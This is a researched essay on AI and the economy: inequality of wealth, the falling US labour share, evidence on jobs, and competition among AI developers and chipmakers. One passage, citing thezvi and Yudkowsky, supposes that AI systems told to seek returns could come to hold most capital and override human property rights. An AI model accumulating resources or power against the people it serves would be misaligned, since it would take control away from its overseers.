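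Bad investing breaks up fortunes too, and caution can be as damaging as recklessness. If an investment has an even chance each year of tripling the stake or wiping it out, an investor who bets everything will eventually go bust. Betting 10% of the fortune each year typically makes it grow by about 4% a year, and betting 25% by about 6%, the highest rate available. Betting half typically produces no growth at all. The 25% comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If investors save equally and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will, given enough time, almost certainly own nearly everything.

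Philanthropy might disperse fortunes, though not if foundations hold on to the money. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, so one that earned 30% a year could meet that requirement and still grow by about a quarter annually. Wars and other shocks have also destroyed fortunes, and Trammell and Patel's prediction depends on AI making the world more stable. Full automation fairly directly implies that wage-earning savers and human founders would disappear, but not that wars, confiscations and bad decisions by heirs would end.

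### Why poorer countries could stop catching up

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Rich countries need new technology to grow, while poor countries can import existing equipment and make better use of their workers. Suppose a clothing company opens a factory in a poor country because wages are low. Its machines make local workers more productive, and their pay rises.

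If robots can run a factory, low wages are no longer a reason to build it in a particular country. The company may build there anyway, but the profits go to its owners, who may live abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore subtract the earnings of foreign-owned machines and AI when they calculate a country's income. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

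Some poor countries have minerals or energy that an automated economy would need. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's. A poor country could also catch up by saving more. If it began with a tenth of a rich country's capital per person, and its capital grew at 12% a year against the rich country's 10%, it would reach the same level after about 128 years.

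Poorer countries might keep catching up with richer ones even after office work is automated. Growiec and colleagues point out that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers, who make up much of the workforce in poorer countries. Cheap machine-made goods could also raise living standards even in countries that fall further behind.

### Would human fortunes survive?

thezvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, and calls this "basic math". The objection is to the premises they leave unstated, which include human survival as well as continued human ownership and secure property rights. The best returns would go to AI systems told to seek them, so if those systems could own property, they would end up with the capital.

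Property law may not protect people who have lost every other kind of power. thezvi notes that societies have often taken the property of groups that were rich but weak. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, compares relying on legal title against superintelligent AI to waving an index card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. This is a strong objection to a forecast that today's billionaires' heirs will own the galaxies, but a weaker one to the claim that ownership would narrow for as long as people hold the assets and courts enforce their titles.

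Voters might also intervene long before that point. The blogger betterthanrandom argues in *Let them eat Nvidia chips* that, unless the change happened almost overnight, people would elect or install a government that redistributed wealth. Trammell and Patel are predicting what happens if governments don't act, and they think redistribution would be easier under full automation while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

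### Does it matter if everyone is richer?

In the compounding example, the slower-growing family has $117 million after 50 years. thezvi considers absolute living standards more important than relative ones, and would be content with a thousand times today's wealth and no ageing even if other people owned galaxies. The economist Tom Holden argues more narrowly that inequality in what people consume matters and inequality in what they own does not. Patel disagrees with thezvi, who reports that Patel would object to the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year.

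But the slower family started with $1 million. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have no investment income however high returns were. thezvi agrees that people without capital or valuable labour would starve, however cheap goods became, unless somebody supported them. In such a rich economy, a very small tax could pay for that support.

Relative wealth would still determine who gets things that machines can't make more of. Trammell and Patel give the example of the world's most beautiful beach, which the very rich would bid for while ignoring ordinary houses. According to thezvi, a better reason to worry about relative wealth is that a large enough fortune soon becomes power, including power over whether everyone else keeps receiving support.

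## What do jobs, wages and the labour share show so far?

American workers receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since the official series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts this labour share at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026. According to the newsletter Popular Information, the bureau's figure was 52.8% in the second quarter and 63.9% at the start of 2000.

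On a broader measure, labour's share is now below half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports, from Commerce Department data, that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is all the income that production in the country generates. It totals about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth roughly $330 billion. Employees are on track to receive less than half of it in 2026, for the first full year since records began in 1929.

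### Two ways to measure the labour share

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share | Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the economy | Businesses other than farms | Everything, including government and housing |
| What counts as labour income | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the work of the self-employed | Employees' pay and benefits only |
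| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |

Suppose a self-employed plumber earns $80,000. The bureau counts part of that as pay by assuming that self-employed people earn about as much per hour as employees. The broader measure counts none of it as employee pay, so the $80,000 lowers the labour share just as profit would. Including housing also lowers the share, because statisticians count the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants as income, and nobody earns a wage from it. Including government raises the share, since most of the income it generates is public employees' pay, but the broader measure is still lower than the bureau's figure.

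The bureau's measure of the labour share fell by about a tenth of a percentage point in three months. Journalists often describe this measure as a share of national income or of GDP, which gives the false impression that the share dropped from 52.8% to 49.6% in that time.

A falling share doesn't mean that pay is falling. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple rule: the labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than average pay after inflation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. The difference of 1.7% would take a share of about 53.6% down to 52.7%. (This is approximate, because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, and the prices of what businesses produce can move differently.)

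Average pay also says little about the typical employee, since large raises for a few stars lift it too.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The US labour share began to fall about two decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a speech on 12 November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So of the roughly eleven percentage points lost since 2000, about seven or more were lost years before ChatGPT's release.

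AI therefore cannot have caused most of the fall, but it could have contributed to the latest part. Barr said the decline sped up after the pandemic and had been particularly steep over the past year, when companies were also adopting AI quickly.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the New York Fed, compares the years since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the labour share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Its path since COVID looks more like the older pattern, and the researchers see little reason to expect it to evolve differently from past episodes.

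The New York Fed also found that the decline in the labour share, like those in the two previous recessions, came entirely from changes within industries, not from a shift towards industries that pay out less of their income in wages. Both kinds of change can lower the overall share. If two industries are the same size, and one pays out 70% of its income in wages and the other 40%, the overall share is 55%. It would fall to 52% if the second industry grew to 60% of the economy, or if both stayed the same size and each cut its wage share by three points.

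Both results are useful evidence against a sudden break caused by AI, but the comparison of industries stops in 2024. The researchers published in June 2026, and the bureau's figure then fell by almost a point between the first and second quarters, so the pattern may now look less like an ordinary cycle.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts AI's role in the falling labour share for a different reason. He argues that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, investment in equipment, and cost-cutting by firms that had hired too many people after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*).

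Productivity statistics fit this reasonably well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. For most of the period since 1947, though, productivity grew at a similar pace and the labour share hardly moved. Daco's argument explains where the extra output came from, but not why pay didn't keep up.

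### Automation, markups, bargaining power and bookkeeping

Economists have proposed many explanations for the decline in the labour share. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews the literature and finds that the published explanations, added together, account for the decline "many times over".

Suppose, for example, that a retailer installs warehouse robots, undercuts its competitors and drives a unionised chain out of business. A researcher who compares retailers by their use of robots will blame automation for the lost wages. Another who looks at the retailer's growing market share will blame market power, and a third will blame the decline of unions. Each has found a real cause, but they have all counted the same lost wages. Comparing industries also misses effects that spread from one to another, such as when the former shop workers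 take jobs in restaurants.

**Automation.** The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) found that the labour share fell in many narrowly defined industries between 2019 and 2025, and that technological change helped to explain the pattern. This is the best recent evidence that technology matters, but technology includes everything from accounting software to better machine tools, so the effect isn't necessarily due to AI. Factory robots don't look like a promising explanation for the most recent years either, because output per hour in manufacturing has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019.

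**Market power.** A markup is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a product, including $65 on wages. If it charges $100, labour's share of the revenue is 65%. If it faces little competition and charges $120, labour's share is 54%, even though the firm uses the same technology and still needs all its workers.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If nothing else had changed, a rise that large would have cut a labour share of 64% to about 48%, well below its actual level in 2016. Either other forces pushed the share up or the estimate is too high. Critics think the estimate is too high, because the rise is much smaller if marketing and management are counted as production costs.

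Profit figures since the pandemic are consistent with market power. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, non-financial companies' profits per unit of output rose 18.7%, while their labour costs per unit fell 0.8%. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. Adding more machines should ordinarily push the return down, so something else must have held it up, which could be higher markups or new technology that made capital more useful.

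The Boston Fed found only limited evidence that market power had increased by itself since the pandemic. It did not rule out a combined explanation, in which technology gives some firms an advantage that they use to charge more.

**Bargaining power.** Low unemployment used to help raise workers' share of income, at least late in an expansion. Bernstein points out that the share has recently been falling despite low unemployment, and takes this as a sign that workers have lost bargaining power. The pattern is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether the cause is weaker unions or technology that makes workers easier to replace, since both would hold wages down.

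Policy changes under the second Trump administration are too recent to explain a decline that began in 2001, though they could add to it. Popular Information reports that the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, went nearly a year without enough members to decide cases. It oversaw 1,498 elections in 2025, 30% fewer than in 2024. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let employers classify more workers as independent contractors. That could cost workers money. It would also lower the 49.6% figure, even if those workers earned as much as before, because a contractor's earnings don't count as employee compensation.

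Business owners have already had a similar effect on recorded labour income by changing how they are taxed. In a "pass-through" business, profits go directly onto the owners' personal tax returns. If a doctor who owns a clinic reorganises it this way and takes less salary and more profit, recorded labour income falls, even though the doctor does the same work for the same money.

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* that the corporate labour share would have fallen about a third less between 1978 and 2017 if businesses had kept the legal forms they used before a 1986 tax reform. The Becker Friedman Institute puts the full fall at five percentage points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so roughly 3.4 points remain after the correction. The remaining fall is concentrated in manufacturing and among very successful "superstar" firms.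 The data end in 2017, so they can't show how much changes in legal form have contributed since.

Another accounting problem may matter more as AI spreads. Both headline measures use gross income, which includes depreciation (the value that machines and buildings lose each year). Nobody can spend that part of income without running down the country's capital. The Tax Foundation, an American tax policy think tank, removes depreciation and taxes such as tariffs, and finds that labour's share of the remaining private income is within its historical range.

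Here is how the two results can differ, with made-up numbers for an economy whose income is $100 in both years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $52 | $50 |
| Depreciation | $13 | $17 |
| Taxes on production | $7 | $8 |
| Profit, interest and rent | $28 | $25 |
| Labour share of gross income | 52% | 50% |
| Labour share of net income | 65% | 67% |

AI chips lose their value much faster than offices or railways do. A country that fills its data centres with them could therefore report a falling gross labour share even if its investors were no better off after replacing worn-out chips. Depreciation doesn't fully explain the US decline, though, because profits have also risen sharply. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384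 billion in the second, and its profit measure already deducts depreciation. The Boston Fed also considers the post-pandemic decline in the labour share robust to different definitions. A share can fall for several years and still be within its historical range, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Investment in AI could hold down wages first

AI might affect workers even before it can do their jobs. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centres employ far fewer people per dollar invested than factories or office buildings, so this shift reduces demand for labour. He expects slower wage growth, or conceivably falling real wages, rather than mass unemployment.

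This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Part of the effect should show up as a shift between industries. The New York Fed found almost no contribution from such shifts up to 2024, but most of the AI spending came later. According to Roytburg, American net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Making these imported computers doesn't employ Americans. But Roytburg also reports that data centres are keeping construction busy, and that one manager told the Federal Reserve the industry would be in recession without them.

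### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment shows no sign of a collapse. In February 2026, Barr saw little evidence that AI was driving up unemployment, investingLive reported. In December, International Business Times noted that weekly claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to their lowest level in decades. However, claims would hardly rise if companies stopped recruiting graduates instead of dismissing staff, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

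Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for that kind of change in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Software development and customer service rank high, for example, while home health care ranks low. They then compared workers of the same age in higher- and lower-ranked occupations within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would affect both groups.

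In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. For example, if a firm's young staff in the least exposed jobs grew by 5%, its young staff in the most exposed jobs would have shrunk by about 9%. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no comparable decline. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work.

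The comparison within firms addresses the objection that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. It is less useful for ruling out causes that affected one occupation everywhere. Higher interest rates, for instance, might have made all firms postpone software projects. The timing also slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, since employment began to diverge soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised any work around it. The age pattern is harder to explain without AI, though a general hiring freeze would also hurt newcomers most.

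*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), a study from Yale's Budget Lab, found much less. It compared how quickly Americans moved between occupations after ChatGPT's release with how quickly they did so after computers and the internet arrived. The mix of jobs was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

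Both results can be right. Suppose young workers hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment falls by 13% and nobody else's changes, the occupation loses about 1% of its jobs. This drop in young workers' employment would be a serious problem for new graduates but very hard to spot in national statistics.

Employers' accounts are more reassuring. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), whose title gives its main finding, uses the New York Fed's surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. It is more recent than the two 2025 studies, but it covers one region and relies on reports from managers, who may not think of it as a job cut when they decide not to advertise a junior post.

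### Evidence from Europe

The Boston Fed notes that the labour share has fallen noticeably in both developed and developing economies over recent decades. This counts against explanations that depend entirely on US tax law or US unions.

Denmark has some of the best data on AI and pay, because researchers can link surveys to government records of what people earn. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI might be expected to change, including accounting, teaching and software development. Those who used AI reported saving about 3% of their working time. The records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

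This is a stronger result than a failure to find an effect, but it covers only the first two years of chatbots, so it provides little evidence about AI agents that complete whole projects. An average over all workers is also consistent with losses among the youngest.

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) studied the labour share directly in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*. They used patents to measure how much AI technology each region developed between 2000 and 2017. When a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5% to 1.6%. With the average share at 52%, that is a loss of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

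So an older generation of AI may already have moved some income from workers to owners. But the regions that invent AI aren't necessarily the ones that use it, and their labour share may be lower partly because their companies collect profits from customers elsewhere. A study that ends in 2017 also can't show how language models have affected the labour share.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

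The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or a little under 5%. Even the full 1.2 million is a small part of normal turnover, since American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Telling investors that AI has made 1,000 people unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are weak or that managers hired too many people in 2021. A company may also say it cut jobs "because of AI" when it needed the money for chips, in which case the layoffs result from the AI boom even though no AI system is doing the workers' jobs.

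Announcements can also understate the jobs lost to AI. A firm that wants to avoid bad publicity can call the same decision a restructuring, or wait for people to leave and not replace them. Announcements therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jobs lost to AI. Press releases rarely contain any of the evidence needed to show that AI replaced the workers: that the company kept producing as much after they left, that AI did their former tasks, and that the company didn't quietly rehire or send the work to contractors.

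### What full automation would look like in the figures

A labour share below 50% has no special economic meaning. The firm with the 20% markup had a labour share of 54% and still couldn't operate without its staff. If it raised its price to $140, its labour share would fall to 46%, but it would be no closer to automation. Because a higher markup can lower the labour share in this way, the recent decline can't show that σ, the elasticity of substitution, has risen above 1.

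Extrapolating the trend in the labour share doesn't help either, because it assumes that whatever lowered the share in the past, including tax planning and weaker unions, will go on doing so at the same speed. The share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, a rate that would bring it to zero in roughly 125 years. At the past year's pace of about one point, it would take just over 50 years.

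Under full automation, businesses could expand without human workers. Since the end of 2019, American businesses outside farming have increased their output by 2.7% a year and their hours of work by 0.4% a year, so they still use more labour as they grow. In the latest year, output rose 2.6% and hours only 0.2%. Weak hiring or slow growth in the number of people available to work could explain that gap, even if AI contributed little.

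None of this is good evidence that full automation is far away, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model looks the same for decades either way. Pay in individual occupations might give an earlier warning, if it falls to Restrepo's ceiling, the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. This has always happened to a few occupations, and their workers have found other work. It would be much more alarming if wages fell to that ceiling in one occupation after another, and soon did the same in the jobs people moved to.

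## Will a few firms and states keep hold of advanced AI?

Suppose an accountant charges $50 an hour, and an AI system can do an hour's worth of that work with $2 of chips and electricity. If many companies sell such systems, competition pushes the price towards $2 and clients keep most of the saving. A company with no competitors could charge $49 and keep nearly all of the saving itself. The accountant loses the work in both cases.

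Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Competition tends not to last in such a market, even if nobody breaks the law. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) warns that one or a few sellers already dominate parts of the AI supply chain. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds fierce competition between AI developers, but also strong forces that could end it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) predicts that the competition will last.

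### Why the leaders might pull away

After training a model, a developer can serve each additional customer for little more than the cost of running the chips. If training costs F and each answer costs c, then Q answers cost F + cQ. The average cost per answer is F/Q + c, which falls as Q grows. If two firms each train a model and split the customers, their combined cost is 2F + cQ. For example, if training costs $1 billion and running the model for all customers costs $5 billion, one firm can supply everyone for $6 billion, while two firms would spend a total of $7 billion. The same model can write software, check contracts and plan holidays, so a developer that leads in one industry can enter another cheaply.

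Training advanced AI models has become much more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on frontier models had roughly tripled every year. At that pace, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion in 2031. The growth would have to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

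Developers with enough money may still have to queue for chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Data centres also need a lot of electricity, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. A company that signs contracts early can secure capacity that a later rival can't get at any reasonable price. Researchers like to work where compute is plentiful, so new companies often have to pay extra to hire them.

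All this favours companies that can raise enormous sums. Until recently, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon financed much of the AI boom from their own profits, according to Fortune (2026). Independent developers have to raise money from investors. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and some of its shareholders sold $81 billion of stock. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that this was the largest initial public offering on record.

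The leader may also benefit most from AI that speeds up AI research, the effect Barr described. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and AI doubles the leader's pace of research but raises the follower's by only half because the follower's AI is weaker. After a year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and the follower has made 18 months' worth, so the gap has grown from six months to twelve. The gap would grow more slowly if further advances became much harder to find, or if the follower could use the leader's tools.

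Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file an S-1, a document describing its business and risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as a bet on this loop, using AI to improve AI. On that reading, the company also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

### How followers catch up

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't later raise the price or take it back. Goldstein and Salib find that Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and others regularly release open models that would have been the best in the world six months earlier. In late 2026 open models were still only months behind. A leading developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for work that no free model can do yet.

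OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind the model. Other companies can now copy DeepSeek's published methods.

The comparison understates the cost of following the leader closely, though, because V3 came 21 months after GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $16 million 21 months later, and DeepSeek spent even less. A developer that matched the leader after six months would still pay about 60% of what the leader paid.

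Goldstein and Salib have a second argument that is more convincing over short periods. A model's performance improves only slowly as its developer adds compute, so a company that spends a tenth as much can build a model that is only slightly worse. Whether customers would accept a slightly worse model depends on the job. An AI agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right will do so about 13% of the time.

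Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Leading developers can forbid distillation in their terms of use and block suspicious accounts. They can also keep their best models for internal use, since competitors can't distil a model they can't question.

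Competition has already cut prices. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process) for its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one that August.

Customers can switch between models or pay for several, as someone may prefer Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics. AI developers also have some choice of suppliers. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra worried that it could use this position to strangle the company. But in February 2026 Amazon, a rival cloud provider, joined a $110 billion investment round in OpenAI.

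### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In the simple formula above, one firm is always cheaper than two, so AI fits the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib's better point is that the saving is small compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that answering ChatGPT users' questions costs around $5 billion a year, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was over $13 billion. A market that large can support several developers, even if they duplicate each other's training.

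The room for competing firms could disappear if training costs grew faster than the market. Suppose staying at the frontier costs a firm $1 billion a year, and customers together pay $8 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. The market could then support at most eight equal firms. If the cost of staying at the frontier tripled every year and the market grew more slowly, it would support fewer firms over time.

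| Yearly growth in what customers pay above running costs | Firms now | Firms after two years | Firms after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Triples | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Quadruples | 8 | 14 | 25 |

(A price war would lower all these numbers, because it would reduce what customers pay.)

Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. Recent revenue growth supports Goldstein and Salib's view. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who calls this disappointing. Four such quarters would more than quadruple it. But one company's revenue is an imperfect guide to the whole market, and staying at the frontier costs more than the $1 billion for a training run. A developer also has to pay for researchers, experiments and failed attempts, and keep paying as long as its rivals do.

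The two papers agree more than their titles suggest about network effects, which occur when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Facebook is more useful if your friends are on it, but you gain little when a stranger joins ChatGPT. Developers can learn from users' conversations, but neither paper treats this as the main way models improve. Goldstein and Salib point out that models now improve largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This process depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users.

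The feedback loop, in which AI does more and more of the research, is a bigger threat to their argument. If followers remain about six months behind as this happens, the leader's advantage isn't compounding. If the gap grows to a year and then two, fast following will do little to hold down the prices of the most advanced models. Those prices also depend on how much customers will pay for the best model when one from six months ago is free.

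Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that the evidence does not yet support predictions of monopoly, because nobody has shown lasting market power or harm to competition. This fairly describes the market for AI models so far, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because many digital platforms also went through years of costly competition before one or two winners began to earn monopoly profits.

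Competition might not spread economic power very widely. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each have revenue of $10 trillion and together automate about 6% of the economy. Fierce competition keeps their profit margins at 1%, so each earns $100 billion, a smaller share of world output than Google earns today. Customers get most of the benefit. The companies would still be immensely powerful, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, because much of the economy would rely on their work.

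The result also depends heavily on the 1% margin. At 30%, the four companies would together earn $12 trillion a year, or almost 2% of world output. Investors don't seem to expect thin margins, though they may be wrong. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. At 20 times annual profit, that would require $75 billion a year in profit, which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate.

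### Chips, data centres, models and applications

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models. They accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and they make no prediction about them. This is a large exception, because if models became a cheap commodity but one company made all the chips, much of the profit could go to the chipmaker.

Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to an estimate from early 2024. That estimate is old and excludes the specialised AI chips that Google designs for itself. AMD and Intel are trying to compete at the top of the market. But several of these companies depend on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which buys its most advanced machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Those bottlenecks would remain even if more companies designed chips.

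**Data centres.** Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from the AI race. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, it still has to rent computers. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they can collect both rent and part of its profits.

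Goldstein and Salib count three or four companies developing frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Their positions have changed quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. If that is right, customers switch when a competitor offers better models.

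Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Ortutay. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $67 billion a year. Few new companies could commit that much. But part of the money will presumably pay for serving customers, so not all of it is a fixed cost of entering the market.

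**Applications.** Google and Microsoft have put their own AI into Gmail and Office, so a start-up that sells an AI writing assistant has to compete with a feature already in its customers' word processor. It may even rent its model from the company that makes that feature. Open-weight models can reduce this dependence, but they don't help the start-up win customers.

### The United States, China and everyone else

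All the developers on Goldstein and Salib's list of frontier companies are American-owned, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Much of the competition from open-weight models comes from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. This competition helps keep prices low for American customers. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing their models, or the US government banned those models, the leading American developers would face less competition at home.

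The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government has responded by subsidizing domestic chipmaking, including through a $47.5 billion fund. The European Union's 2023 chip plan came to €43 billion. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are larger than either, which suggests how hard it would be for a medium-sized country to build a frontier developer with public money.

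A country without a frontier developer can rent foreign models or run open-weight ones. Renting gives it the best models without the cost of training them, but the payments go abroad, and the supplier or its government can cut off access. A hospital system that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides. It still needs imported chips and skilled engineers, and it depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

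### Unequal access to AI agents

Within a country, some people will have better AI than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines access to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It covers whether people can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run.

Suppose a tenant has one free AI agent to check a lease. The landlord's company has hundreds, which compare every lease in the city, draft replies and negotiate with the tenant's agent. The landlord has an advantage even if all the agents are equally capable. Companies could always hire more staff than a tenant could, but agents can handle thousands of small disputes that would not have justified an employee's wages.

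The advantage of having more agents is limited. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on hard tasks, but the benefit shrank quickly when the agents were too similar. If a hundred copies of the same agent review a lease, for example, they tend to find the same clause.

Falling prices should make basic agents available to almost everyone. But if the price of a token falls to an eighth of what it was and a difficult task uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs two and a half times as much. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but unequal access to the most valuable uses. They also expect the companies that control software, payment systems and databases to have a lot of influence, because an agent that can't reach an airline's booking system can't book a flight. These are mostly predictions, since capable agents haven't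 been in wide use for long.

AI agents could also reduce inequality, because people who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant gain more from a cheap substitute than people who already employ both.

### What a crash would do

Even if investors lose heavily on AI, the industry may not become less concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Wheeler warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with American railways, unless regulators act first.

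Railway construction boomed and collapsed three times between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune, and at its peak it took up nearly 5% of the US economy. Many railways went bankrupt, and financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised them into larger groups. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

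The same thing could happen in AI if independent developers ran out of money while the largest technology companies still had plenty. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a struggling developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

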